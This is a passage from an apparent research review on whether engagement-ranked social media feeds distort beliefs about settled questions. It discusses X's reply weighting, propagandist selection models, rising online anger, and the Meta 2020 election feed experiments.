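The researchers didn't test whether replies cause the change. Their figures on individual reactions come from 961 reactions by 149 people, so if the 6.8% share for replies applies to these, the figures for replies rest on about 65 replies. A general lean in X's ranking towards conservative values would also produce a gap between the parties, even without any quarrels. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein allows that there may simply be more right-wing content on X. Three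 of the researchers call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun" in an article that Stuff reprinted, but in the paper the researchers are more cautious and call for a causal test.

Better support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, who responded on August 18, 2026 that the finding "is no longer true". According to 404 Media, Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction), and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait about tenfold. If the multiplier works as described, a 2% chance of replying to a friend now counts as much as a 30% chance of replying to a stranger.

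Bier therefore confirms the problem but says X has fixed it. His admission is more convincing than his claim of a fix, because he offered no data that outsiders could check. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports no improvement in its reporter's feed, but one person's feed is weak evidence too. Epstein and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so their figures describe the older system.

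### Adding quick reactions to slow ones

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (September 2026), Pan Li and Shuang Gao blame misinformation's faster spread on adding predicted reactions into one score, which lets enough likes make up for having almost no replies. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions, which take one click and little thought, and replies and quotes as slow ones, because a person has to read the post and write something. They argue that posts from unreliable sources depend mainly on quick reactions, and that adding the two kinds together hides this.

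Suppose post A has a 60% chance of a like, a 30% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has chances of 10%, 5% and 4%. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, A scores 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.135 = 0.735 and B scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.64. A ranks higher even though it has only a 1% chance of a reply. Halving the weight on replies increases A's lead, to 0.67 against 0.37.

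Li and Gao instead multiply the score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the slow reactions:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{slow}} - \theta)/c}}$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $c$ sets how sharply the gate opens. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, the gate is 0.16 for A and 0.92 for B. Their scores become 0.12 and 0.59, so B ranks higher.

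The researchers tried this in a simulation based on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. They classed tweets as low or high in credibility by the websites they linked to. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility tweets and 46% on high-credibility ones. The gate cut the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by 5% at one threshold and by 8% at a stricter one. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, about three-quarters widened the credibility gap, and none narrowed it even 80% as much as the gate did.

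This complaint is narrower than the general objection to engagement ranking. The gated ranker still predicts reactions and ranks posts higher for getting them, and expected engagement per view rose in the simulation. If Li and Gao are right, a platform could fix the fault by changing one formula and keep its business model. Critics of engagement ranking would expect that change to help little, because they think reactions are poor evidence of what is worth showing.

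Researchers disagree most about replies. Li and Gao count a reply as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues found that replies were more likely than other reactions to go to posts that clashed with a user's values. A gate that requires replies might hold back a false headline that people share without reading, but let through a post written to start a fight.

The simulation's own checks suggest that this risk is real. When a language model rated the claims in 400 tweets, the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the rest. Li and Gao also found that 851 tweets with Community Notes, which are corrections and context written by X's users, relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without notes. Misleading claims in this sample seem to have attracted more disagreement than approval. If so, a rule that rewards replies would help them.

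The word "faster" in the title could also mislead, because on the real platform, low-credibility tweets in the sample got on average about a third as many views as high-credibility ones. The simulation estimates how many views they would get under a different rule. The gate left the top tenth of tweets unchanged, so someone who reads only the top of the feed might notice no difference.

### Why friends don't settle it

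In a standard model of social influence, people who disagree but talk to each other eventually agree, because each person keeps moving towards the average opinion of their friends. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) adds to this model a platform that recommends content close to what each person already thinks.

In the simplest version there are two friends, with opinions $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The first friend's opinion changes at the rate

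$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = a(x_2 - x_1) + b(s_1 - x_1)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the friend's pull and $b$ the strength of the platform's. The recommended content has opinion $s_1$, which is 1 if the person is right of zero and −1 if they are left of it. The second friend follows the same rule with the roles swapped.

If the two stay on opposite sides, they settle where the pulls cancel, at $b/(2a+b)$ and $-b/(2a+b)$, which leaves a gap of $2b/(2a+b)$. The gap is 0.4 when the platform pulls half as hard as the friend, 0.67 when both pull equally hard, and 1.67 when the platform pulls ten times as hard.

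The two friends keep disagreeing as long as neither crosses zero, because the platform's recommendations change sides only when a person does. The friend pulls someone just left of zero to the right with strength $a x_2$, while the platform pulls them to the left with strength $b$. That person crosses only if the friend's opinion, $x_2$, is greater than $b/a$. Opinions in this model never exceed 1, so if the platform pulls at least as hard as the friend ($b \ge a$), two people who start on opposite sides will stay there forever.

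When the platform's pull is weaker, the outcome depends on where the two friends start. If it pulls half as hard as each friend does, friends who start at −0.5 and 0.5 settle at −0.2 and 0.2. Friends who start at −0.9 and 0.9 settle at the same points, much closer together than they began, but the platform stops them from agreeing completely. Friends who start at −0.1 and 0.9 both end up at 1, because the one with the strong opinion pulls the other across the middle. Candogan and colleagues prove that two large groups with enough friendships behave in roughly the same way.

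The model's conclusion depends on the platform showing people views like their own, which fits poorly with a feed full of infuriating opponents. In the model, an opponent's post would pull the reader's opinion towards it, so a feed of quarrels would speed up agreement. Combining the model with the evidence on replies would require assuming that hostile posts push people away, which may not always be true.

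### When the keenest readers set the ranking

A feed can also divide its audience without making anyone angry, if the people with the strongest views react most and their reactions decide what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, in May and June 2025, 432 US participants gave their positions on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic they saw ten articles about a single event, two from each of five political positions, in random order. They clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it.

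Participants tended to choose articles on their own side of the issue, and were about 9% more likely to click an article one place higher on the list. About half of those with the strongest views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

The second experiment had 1,534 participants, and the rankings changed as they used them. In one version, every click added one point to an article's popularity and everyone saw the same list. In the other, a like or share added 100 more points, and left, center and right participants each saw a list based only on their own group's activity. In the second version, participants on the left and right clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist articles. Participants in the center showed no significant change.

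A bonus of 100 points is extreme, and the experiment tested it only together with the separate lists, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The researchers' simulations suggest that the separate lists did more to divide what the two sides read. Each version ran only three times per topic, and participants had to click on something, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

Clicks on extreme articles rose most for vaccination, but "extreme" describes the politics of the outlet. This limits what the result shows about settled questions, because an article from a strongly partisan outlet may report the evidence on vaccines correctly and one from a centrist outlet may give false balance.

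### From what people see to what they believe

Most of this research measures exposure and reactions, and none of it tests whether people know a fact. Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on readers. They asked how tweets changed readers' feelings about each party, but caution that the changes may not last. D'Ignazi and colleagues asked participants for their position on vaccination before showing them the articles, but not afterwards. The model by Candogan and colleagues does not include a correct answer, so agreement between two friends in it does not show that they are right. Experiments that asked people their opinions after changing their feeds have had conflicting results and need separate treatment.

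Joining an argument about climate change could make someone more confident in the right answer, while only reading it could make someone think the question is still open. An audit would find the same angry posts in both people's feeds.

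## The case that selection alone can keep a settled question open

A feed could mislead people about a settled question just by showing them an unrepresentative sample of true posts, without delaying answers or starting quarrels. The evidence on most questions comes from many studies, and some of them support the wrong answer by chance. A reader who sees too many of those will misjudge the overall evidence, even if every study is real and no single post changes her mind. Ranking may also affect what people write.

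Philosophers of science have worked out the effect on readers in some detail. The effect on writers is harder to pin down.

### A propagandist who tells no lies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's practice of promoting whichever independent studies suited it. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists know only that the new treatment's success rate is either 55% or 45%. In each round, those who favour the new treatment try it on a fixed number of patients and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Everyone who hears a result updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

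Policy makers in the model run no studies. They listen to some of the scientists and initially give the new treatment a 25% chance of being better on average. A propagandist sees every study and sends the policy makers only those in which the new treatment succeeded less than half the time.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings and checked what the policy makers believed once every scientist was more than 99% sure of the truth. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists. With the propagandist, they were nearly certain of the wrong answer in many settings, although nobody had faked or hidden a result.

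The policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when each study had more patients. They often did worse when more scientists joined the field. If each policy maker still listened to the same number of scientists, the extra studies mostly gave the propagandist more stray results to pass on.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's belief $B$ in the better treatment changes each round according to

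$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t$$

where $Y_S$ is the scientists' influence, which is always above 1, and $Y_P$ is the propagandist's, which is always below 1. If the product is above 1, the propagandist only slows the policy makers down. If it is below 1, they drift towards the false answer, and a longer debate among the scientists gives them more time to do so.

A policy maker in this model can count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When the researchers prevented this, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained. Feeds often show people the same claim repeatedly.

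The researchers also considered a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only those unfavourable to a new treatment. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. If the propagandist instead ran 1,000 studies of one patient each, about 450 would be failures to report. A post about one person who fell ill after a vaccination resembles a one-patient study, and a platform with millions of users has plenty of such posts.

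### How much selection it takes

Suppose a treatment works 55% of the time, each study has 10 patients, and a reader is deciding between a success rate of 55% and one of 45%. A study with $x$ successes multiplies her odds that the treatment works by

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{2x-10}$$

A study with six successes multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 1.49, one with four divides them by 1.49, and one with five leaves them unchanged. The average study has 5.5 successes, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.22. A reader who starts at 50% and sees an unselected run of studies needs about 23 to become 99% sure that the treatment works.

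Suppose a selector passes on only studies with five or fewer successes. About half of all studies qualify, and they average 4.20 successes, so their average exponent is −1.60. If a share $s$ of the studies she sees comes from the selector and the rest are unselected, the average exponent is $(1-s) - 1.60s$. This is zero when $s = 1/2.60$, or about 38.5%. The studies she sees then average exactly five successes in ten, as if the treatment made no difference.

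| Share of studies that the selector supplies | Average exponent | Studies needed to become 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 23, of the truth |
| 20% | 0.48 | 48, of the truth |
| 30% | 0.22 | 104, of the truth |
| 38.5% | 0 | she never settles |
| 50% | −0.30 | 77, of the falsehood |

The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model is stricter and passes on only studies with fewer than five successes. Those studies average 3.49 successes, so they need to make up only about 25% of all the studies to cancel out the rest.

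The belief of a reader who never settles still wanders from 50%, because individual studies vary. If many readers start at 50% and each sees a different run of 100 studies at the balancing share, about 36% will end up more than 90% sure that the treatment works, and another 36% will be just as sure that it doesn't. This kind of selection therefore produces more factual disagreement than uncertainty, although any of these readers might swing back after another few hundred studies.

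The balance is also delicate. Weatherall and colleagues call an exact tie a knife's edge, and nothing in a ranking formula would hold the share at 38.5%. With a little less selection, readers learn the truth late, and with a little more, they become sure of the falsehood. The model therefore explains long delays and confident mistakes better than it explains permanent doubt. Across a whole population, however, a long delay may look much like permanent doubt, because new people keep meeting the question for the first time.

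### When a feed selects by accident

The arithmetic doesn't depend on motive. The evidence also cancels out if a feed is 2.3 times as likely to show a study with five or fewer successes as one with six or more, perhaps because a failed treatment makes a better story.

A smaller preference could grow to that size. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a loop in which reactions raise a post's position and a higher position brings more reactions. In their model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. Suppose each round of resharing spreads unfavourable studies 1.6 times as far as favourable ones. After one round, a reader learns at about 40% of the normal speed. After two rounds, the advantage is 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, and the evidence the reader sees favours the wrong answer.

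Journalists can also select evidence by accident. Under the Fairness Doctrine, US regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way from 1949 to 1987. Weatherall and colleagues replaced their propagandist with a journalist who follows a similar rule and is the policy makers' only source. Each round, the journalist reports one result in favour of each treatment, repeating an old result if no new one supports that treatment. Policy makers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but balanced reporting never helped them, and often made them move much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

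In the worked example, studies with more than five successes average 6.78, and those with fewer than five average 3.49. A balanced pair, with one study of each kind, therefore still favors the correct answer, so readers eventually reach it. But each study in the pair carries only about a quarter of the usual evidence, so a reader needs about 87 studies instead of 23.

A ranker that favours whatever gets reactions is probably closer to a journalist who reports only surprising results. The researchers also modelled this kind of journalist, who led policy makers to the wrong answer in some settings. But this depended so much on the size of the studies that the researchers considered the results ambiguous, which makes the part of the model most like an engagement-ranked feed the least certain.

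A selector also needs contrary results to choose from, and larger studies produce fewer of them. Half of the studies with 10 patients have no more successes than failures, compared with 18% of those with 100 patients and less than 0.1% of those with 1,000. Many settled questions rest on large bodies of evidence, so a feed that showed only whole studies would soon run out of contrary ones. A feed that can also show anecdotes, cold winters and awkward sentences from otherwise ordinary papers is much less likely to run out of material.

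### The wary reader

A reader who knows the selector's rule can correct for it. About 50% of studies have five or fewer successes if the treatment works, compared with about 74% if it doesn't. Because the selector hides all other studies, she should raise her odds that the treatment works by a factor of 0.74/0.50, or about 1.49, for each study it sends. After this correction, the selector's studies favour the treatment a little, because they average 4.20 successes and would average only 3.79 if it didn't work. She would need about 59 of these studies to become 99% sure of the truth from them alone.

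This doesn't always work. If the selector passed on only studies with exactly four successes, those studies would look the same whether or not the treatment worked. She would also need to know the total number of studies, which a review that counts every study shows but a feed doesn't.

Real readers rarely know the selection rule anyway. Weatherall and colleagues suggest getting evidence from as many scientists as possible and checking whether one source's results look statistically different from everyone else's. They doubt that advice to ignore propagandists would help much, because propagandists often are scientists or pass for them.

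Some kinds of wariness backfire. In a version of the model without any distrust, groups always end in agreement, as *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) reports. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed one thing, which was that scientists trusted evidence less when it came from someone whose beliefs differed from their own. The probability that a scientist gives to a colleague's evidence $E$ being real is

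$$P_f(E) = 1 - \min(1, d \cdot m)\,(1 - P_i(E))$$

where $d$ is the distance between their beliefs, $m$ sets how fast trust falls with distance, and $P_i(E)$ is how likely she thought the evidence was before hearing about it. When $d \cdot m$ reaches 1, $P_f(E)$ equals $P_i(E)$ and she learns nothing from the report. With $m = 2$, a scientist who gives the new treatment a 40% chance ignores everyone who gives it 90% or more.

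Scientists' beliefs can then diverge as their trust in each other falls. Suppose one scientist is 60% confident in a claim and another is 30% confident, and the first gets a result that supports it. Both become more confident, perhaps reaching 88% and 45%, but the more sceptical one moves less because she only partly trusts the other. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so she will discount the other's next result even more.

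Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of runs ended with a lasting split, 40% with everyone right and 10% with everyone wrong. They warn against taking the exact figures seriously, because the figures depend on which settings one includes. When trust fell too slowly for a lasting split, agreement still took two to three times as long as without distrust. Every scientist received all the evidence, so the split didn't come from anything a feed might hide. The researchers compare the split to the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors on both sides want to help patients but dismiss each other's evidence.

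A reader is therefore better off discounting a post for how it reached her than for what its author believes. Feeds make this harder because they show who wrote a post but usually not why the ranker picked it.

### What ranking teaches people who post

So far, the supply of studies has stayed the same and only the selection has changed. Clementson argues that ranking also changes the supply, calling it a "selection environment" in which the kinds of message it rewards gradually become more common.

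If Clementson is right, most experiments on feeds miss part of the effect. They give some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one, but both feeds draw on posts by people who have spent years learning what the ranking rewards, so comparing the two groups can't reveal how ranking has changed what people post. The article is a commentary, though, and Clementson's argument needs evidence that posters respond this way.

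The most extensive evidence concerns anger. *The Rise of Anger*, a 2026 Harvard working paper, covers tweets by US voters and members of Congress, campaign speeches, Reddit comments and congressional floor speeches since the 1870s. It reports that between 2013 and 2025, the share of policy-related sentences expressing anger rose by 35% in voters' tweets and by 72% in tweets by members of Congress. In both groups, angry tweets got around 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion.

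Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions and Policy Views*, measured anger in voters' tweets. According to slides from an earlier version, they had a language model label the emotions in 200,000 sentences, then used the labels to train a second program to classify the rest. They matched Twitter users to electoral registers by name and state to find voters, which gave them 6.4 million tweets from 15,493 people. About 80% of the rise in anger came from the same people writing more angrily, and about 20% from changes in who was posting. This fits better with the idea that people learn from what spreads than with the idea that angry users drove out calm ones.

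The size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. The increase in voters' angry tweets is 95% in the slides, nearly three times the figure in the 2026 version. In a separate sample of 3 million climate change tweets, ending in April 2023, anger rose by 30%.

A rough calculation suggests that people copy successful posts only weakly. Suppose a fifth of posts are angry, angry posts spread 1.6 times as far as calm ones, and people write each month's posts in the proportions they saw the month before. The angry share would rise from 20% to 29%, then 39%, then 51% in three months. The actual rise took years and was smaller. Most people presumably have their own reasons for writing what they do.

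Material that makes people angry can also move them towards the settled answer. In a draft from July 2025, Algan and colleagues described an experiment in which some participants watched a video about a Californian wildfire that blamed a power company's negligence and government favouritism. The video made them angry and strengthened their belief that humans cause climate change. A video meant to frighten people about the same fires had no significant effect. The first video also told viewers who was at fault, so anger may not explain the whole effect.

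### When moderates stop posting

Supply can also change because some people stop posting. *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) models users who each hold a fixed private opinion for or against some proposal. They repeatedly meet other users at random and decide whether to speak and how forcefully. Speaking is more rewarding when their own side uses forceful language and less rewarding when the other side does.

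In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, people with extreme opinions speak most forcefully and moderates tend to keep quiet. Anyone who judges public opinion from the posts will think it is more divided than it is.

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion could be. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 150 firmly reject a scientific finding, 150 firmly accept it and 700 accept it without feeling strongly. If 60% of the people with firm views post about it but only 5% of the others do, readers will see 90 people rejecting the finding and 125 accepting it. They might conclude that 42% of people reject it, when only 15% do.

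Real differences in posting rates may be much smaller. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, about 50% of the people with firm views and about 35% of the others liked or shared articles. If people posted at those rates, the apparent share rejecting the finding would be 19%. Liking an article takes less courage than arguing about it in public, so the true distortion could lie anywhere between these two examples.

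Sarkar and Hadfield add organizations that try to influence who speaks. A "participatory" organization wants as many people as possible to express an opinion. An "ideological" one wants to shift the apparent average towards its position, and its best strategy is to convince people that the other side is more extreme than it is. This makes the discussion more heated and drives more moderates out of it. A recommender that maximizes engagement then matches each user with whichever kind of organization keeps them active, and the population separates into communities. In the ideological communities, the silent members tend to hold moderate views themselves but think everyone else's are extreme.

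The model's main assumption, that people's sense of others' opinions affects whether they speak, has some support. Sarkar and Hadfield cite a meta-analysis of 66 studies that found such a link, including online. The rest of the model has not yet been tested in a similar way, and it covers only perceived consensus among the public, not among experts. Researchers have used the social network Bluesky to test whether a different ranking changes what users take to be normal. Sarkar and Hadfield suggest that platforms should show people less material from ideological organizations, and warn that language models trained on online text could pick up the same distorted picture of public opinion.

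### Whether demand and politicians explain it better

People may simply like angry and unreliable posts, in which case a ranker only reflects that preference. Some of the best evidence for this comes from news links shared in January 2024 on seven platforms, which PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* lists as X, Bluesky, Mastodon, LinkedIn, Truth Social, Gab and GETTR. On all seven, a user's posts linking to lower-quality news got more engagement on average than the same user's posts linking to better news. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* reports that this held even without a ranking algorithm. Higher-quality news was still much more common and got far more engagement in total. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues go further and call it a misperception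 that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content.

This undermines the idea that ranking creates the demand, but Clementson's argument doesn't depend on that idea. A ranker that shows people more of what they react to would still strengthen their existing tastes and reward those who cater to those tastes.

Stafford, in *The better algorithms of our nature*, also replies that a lasting human weakness for negative material can't explain why anger rose from year to year. That is correct, but other things changed too. Harford (2026), in *Rage in the age of X*, points out that people may be angry about real problems, or because Donald Trump both uses and provokes anger. The rise began around 2016, the year Trump won the presidency and Twitter began ranking its main timeline, so the timing fits both explanations.

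Politicians are another possible source. Harford, writing about an earlier version of the anger study, noted that anger had risen sharply in politicians' tweets but much less in their speeches on the floor of Congress. No engagement formula ranks floor speeches, so the difference seemed to point to social media as a cause. The 2026 version weakens that contrast because it reports that anger in floor speeches has also risen sharply over the past decade, to its highest level in a century and a half. Members of Congress may now give speeches with online clips in mind, but they are at least as likely to have become angrier for reasons unrelated to any feed.

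Still, voters don't seem to be just copying politicians. Algan and colleagues found that policymakers' anger rises and falls as power changes hands, whereas citizens' anger has stayed high since it rose. Engagement ranking could help explain why it hasn't faded, and so could a decade of bitter politics.

Democrats account for a disproportionate share of the increase in angry tweets from Congress, according to a study described in *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* (Dolan, 2026). Both parties were posting on the same platform, so a general reward for anger can't explain the difference unless Democrats responded to it more strongly or benefited more from it.

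## The case that feeds change little of what people believe

Many of the researchers who have tested whether seeing angry posts and lopsided evidence changes people's beliefs doubt that it changes them much. In their 2024 review, Budak and colleagues accept that algorithms shape what people see. But they argue that most people see little false or extreme content, that those who see a lot of it mostly went looking for it, and that nobody has produced compelling evidence that it causes broad problems such as polarization. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), the economist David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said it was "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

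Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on several of the experiments behind this view, still held it in 2026. In the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, she said that changes to algorithms have "a huge impact" on what people see and do in their feeds but don't influence their political opinions. She also said that most people aren't very interested in politics, and that those who come across disinformation already have strong views that may lead them to seek it out.

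### Four changes to the feed

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta staff altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of volunteers for about three months and surveyed them before and after the vote. They published the first three experiments in 2023 and the fourth in 2026.

| Change to the feed | Volunteers | Effect on what they saw | Effect on knowledge and attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
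| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | On Facebook, 69% more from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources down 31% | Less knowledge of recent news, no significant change in attitudes |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of posts seen | No measurable change |
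| No posts from untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 on the two platforms | Untrustworthy sources down about 70% | No measurable change |

In these studies, an untrustworthy source is one that Meta's fact-checking partners had caught posting falsehoods at least twice.

Volunteers given the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, the chronological group spent 37% more time per day than the average US user, while the ranked group spent 73% more. The researchers had expected the change to reduce both polarization and knowledge of the campaign, as Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, but they found no significant effect on either.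 The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose from about 2.6% to 4.4% on Facebook, which is a problem for proposals to use the chronological feed as a cure for misinformation.

The second experiment did change what people knew. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* that volunteers who saw no reshared posts knew less about recent news, although it is uncertain how far this would apply to all users. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the political scientist Andrew Guess explained that more reshared posts come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so they inform people on balance. But according to Iyer, removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought various factual claims were.

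The third experiment tested the echo chamber idea. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used Facebook's estimates of people's politics to rank posts lower when they came from friends, pages and groups on a volunteer's side. The average volunteer saw 143 like-minded posts a day out of 267 in the control group, and 92 out of 255 in the treated group. Posts from politically neutral sources filled more of the gap than posts from opponents did, and treated volunteers became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

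Their attitudes changed little. Seven of the eight main measures, including affective polarization and beliefs about election misconduct, shifted by no more than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth, how consistently people's votes and views of candidates followed their ideology, rose by 0.056, though this estimate was less certain. The researchers also looked for effects among particular groups, such as people with strong ideologies or little digital literacy, but none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

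Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, report the most direct test, which removed the untrustworthy sources themselves. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies how misinformation spreads, writes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that none of ten outcomes changed on either platform, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Even people who had seen the most content from these sources showed no effect, though the estimates for them are less precise. But the test removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day.

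Another part of the project tested a much bigger change, leaving a platform altogether. Researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had some of them deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who left Facebook knew less about current events but were better at telling true claims from false ones, and believed three false claims slightly less. This is a small sign that Facebook did spread some false beliefs. It can't show whether ranking was responsible, because people who left also stopped seeing their groups, their friends' posts and the advertisements.

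### An unusually clean feed

The best-known objection to the Meta experiments is that the company changed Facebook's ranked feed while they were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper on the chronological feed didn't mention these changes. Using separate data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. They conclude that the ranked feed may have looked better than the chronological one partly because of the changes Meta made for the election.

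If the emergency changes cut the share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% and left the chronological feed alone, the ranked feed would have had roughly 2.6 / 0.76 = 3.4% without them, still below the chronological feed's 4.4%. Applying the 24% cut to the whole 91-day experiment probably makes the correction too large, because the drop began around election day and so covered only about the last 50 days. However, Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election falsehoods could have hidden part of the drop, so the changes may have cut the share by more than 24%.

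The objection therefore weakens the claim that ranking normally protects people from untrustworthy sources. It does less to explain why attitudes stayed the same, because the two groups still saw very different feeds. It matters more for the fourth experiment, in which the researchers removed posts from feeds that Meta had already cleaned. Guess's team had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

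In April 2025, Meta ended the third-party fact-checking program in the United States that the fourth experiment had used to identify untrustworthy sources. According to UTS, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues accept that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably" as a result.

Other doubts concern who took part and who ran the studies. Only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation to the study that removed reshares from feeds agreed to join. Nyhan and colleagues weighted their volunteers to resemble Facebook's users, but weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to join a study. Michael Wagner, the professor who independently evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over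 what they published, so the company's influence is more likely to have affected which questions they asked than the answers they reported.

### How much a null result rules out

Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on their main measures. Suppose a survey asks people how likely a claim is to be true, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An effect of 0.12 would then be 3.6 points, and an effect of 0.03, like most of those they found, would be about one point. An experiment this size should detect a drop in people's confidence in a claim from 80% to 70% after three months of a feed, but could easily miss a drop from 80% to 79%.

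Whether one point matters depends on how long it lasts. Let $d$ be the effect of three months of a feed on someone's belief, and let $r$ be the share of any effect that survives the next three months. For a person who stays on the feed for years, the total effect approaches

$$\frac{d}{1-r}$$

If $d$ is one point and half of every effect fades each quarter, the total never exceeds 2 points. If 90% of every effect remains after each quarter, the total approaches 10 points. If nothing fades, it reaches 40 points in ten years, though it can't grow indefinitely because the share of people who hold a belief can't go below 0% or above 100%. An experiment that changes someone's feed for three months measures $d$ in all three cases, so its result can't show which one is correct.

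This is why critics say three months is too short, and why sceptics are largely unpersuaded. Budak and colleagues cite research in which effects on attitudes and beliefs faded quickly, which would keep the total small. They think people who constantly see misleading material are the most likely exception. $d$ may also be zero, as most of the estimates suggest. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect didn't depend on how many years someone had been on Facebook, but this does little to settle the question, because $d$ is the same for new and long-time users in the formula.

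Removing posts from a feed may also fail to undo the effect they already had. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts because they thought adding more would be unethical, and they warn that adding them might increase polarization more than removing them reduces it. Someone who came to believe from a feed that scientists disagree about vaccines won't drop that belief just because the posts stop. A later experiment on X found that ranking did shift some opinions, which makes it harder to generalize from the Facebook results.

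The experiments changed one person's feed at a time, and this is the hardest objection to answer with a longer study. The 23,377 volunteers in the like-minded experiment were about one in 10,000 of Facebook's adult users in the United States, and only half of them got the altered feed. Almost everyone they knew kept the usual one. If ranking had persuaded a volunteer's friends that an election was stolen, the volunteer would still have heard the claim from them, online or in person. Milli and colleagues, along with Clementson, point out that the design also misses any effect of ranking on what people post.

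The surveys mostly asked about politics, so they provide limited evidence about settled questions. Of Nyhan and colleagues' eight main measures, the one about election misconduct comes closest to covering a settled question. By the last survey, in December, whether fraud had decided the 2020 election was settled in this report's sense, and changing people's feeds didn't measurably change their views about misconduct. But the president was publicly disputing the result every day, so the effect of seeing a few dozen fewer like-minded posts would have had to compete with his claims. The finding is a poor guide to beliefs about a scientific question that few people hear about outside their feeds.

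### Most people see very little of it

Sceptics also argue, without relying on experiments, that false and extreme content reaches few people. Budak and colleagues collect figures from many studies. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of visits to untrustworthy websites during the 2016 campaign. About 6% of YouTube users accounted for 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Most relevant to settled questions, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. On these figures, the average person in that group consumed more than 500 times as much of it as the average person outside it.

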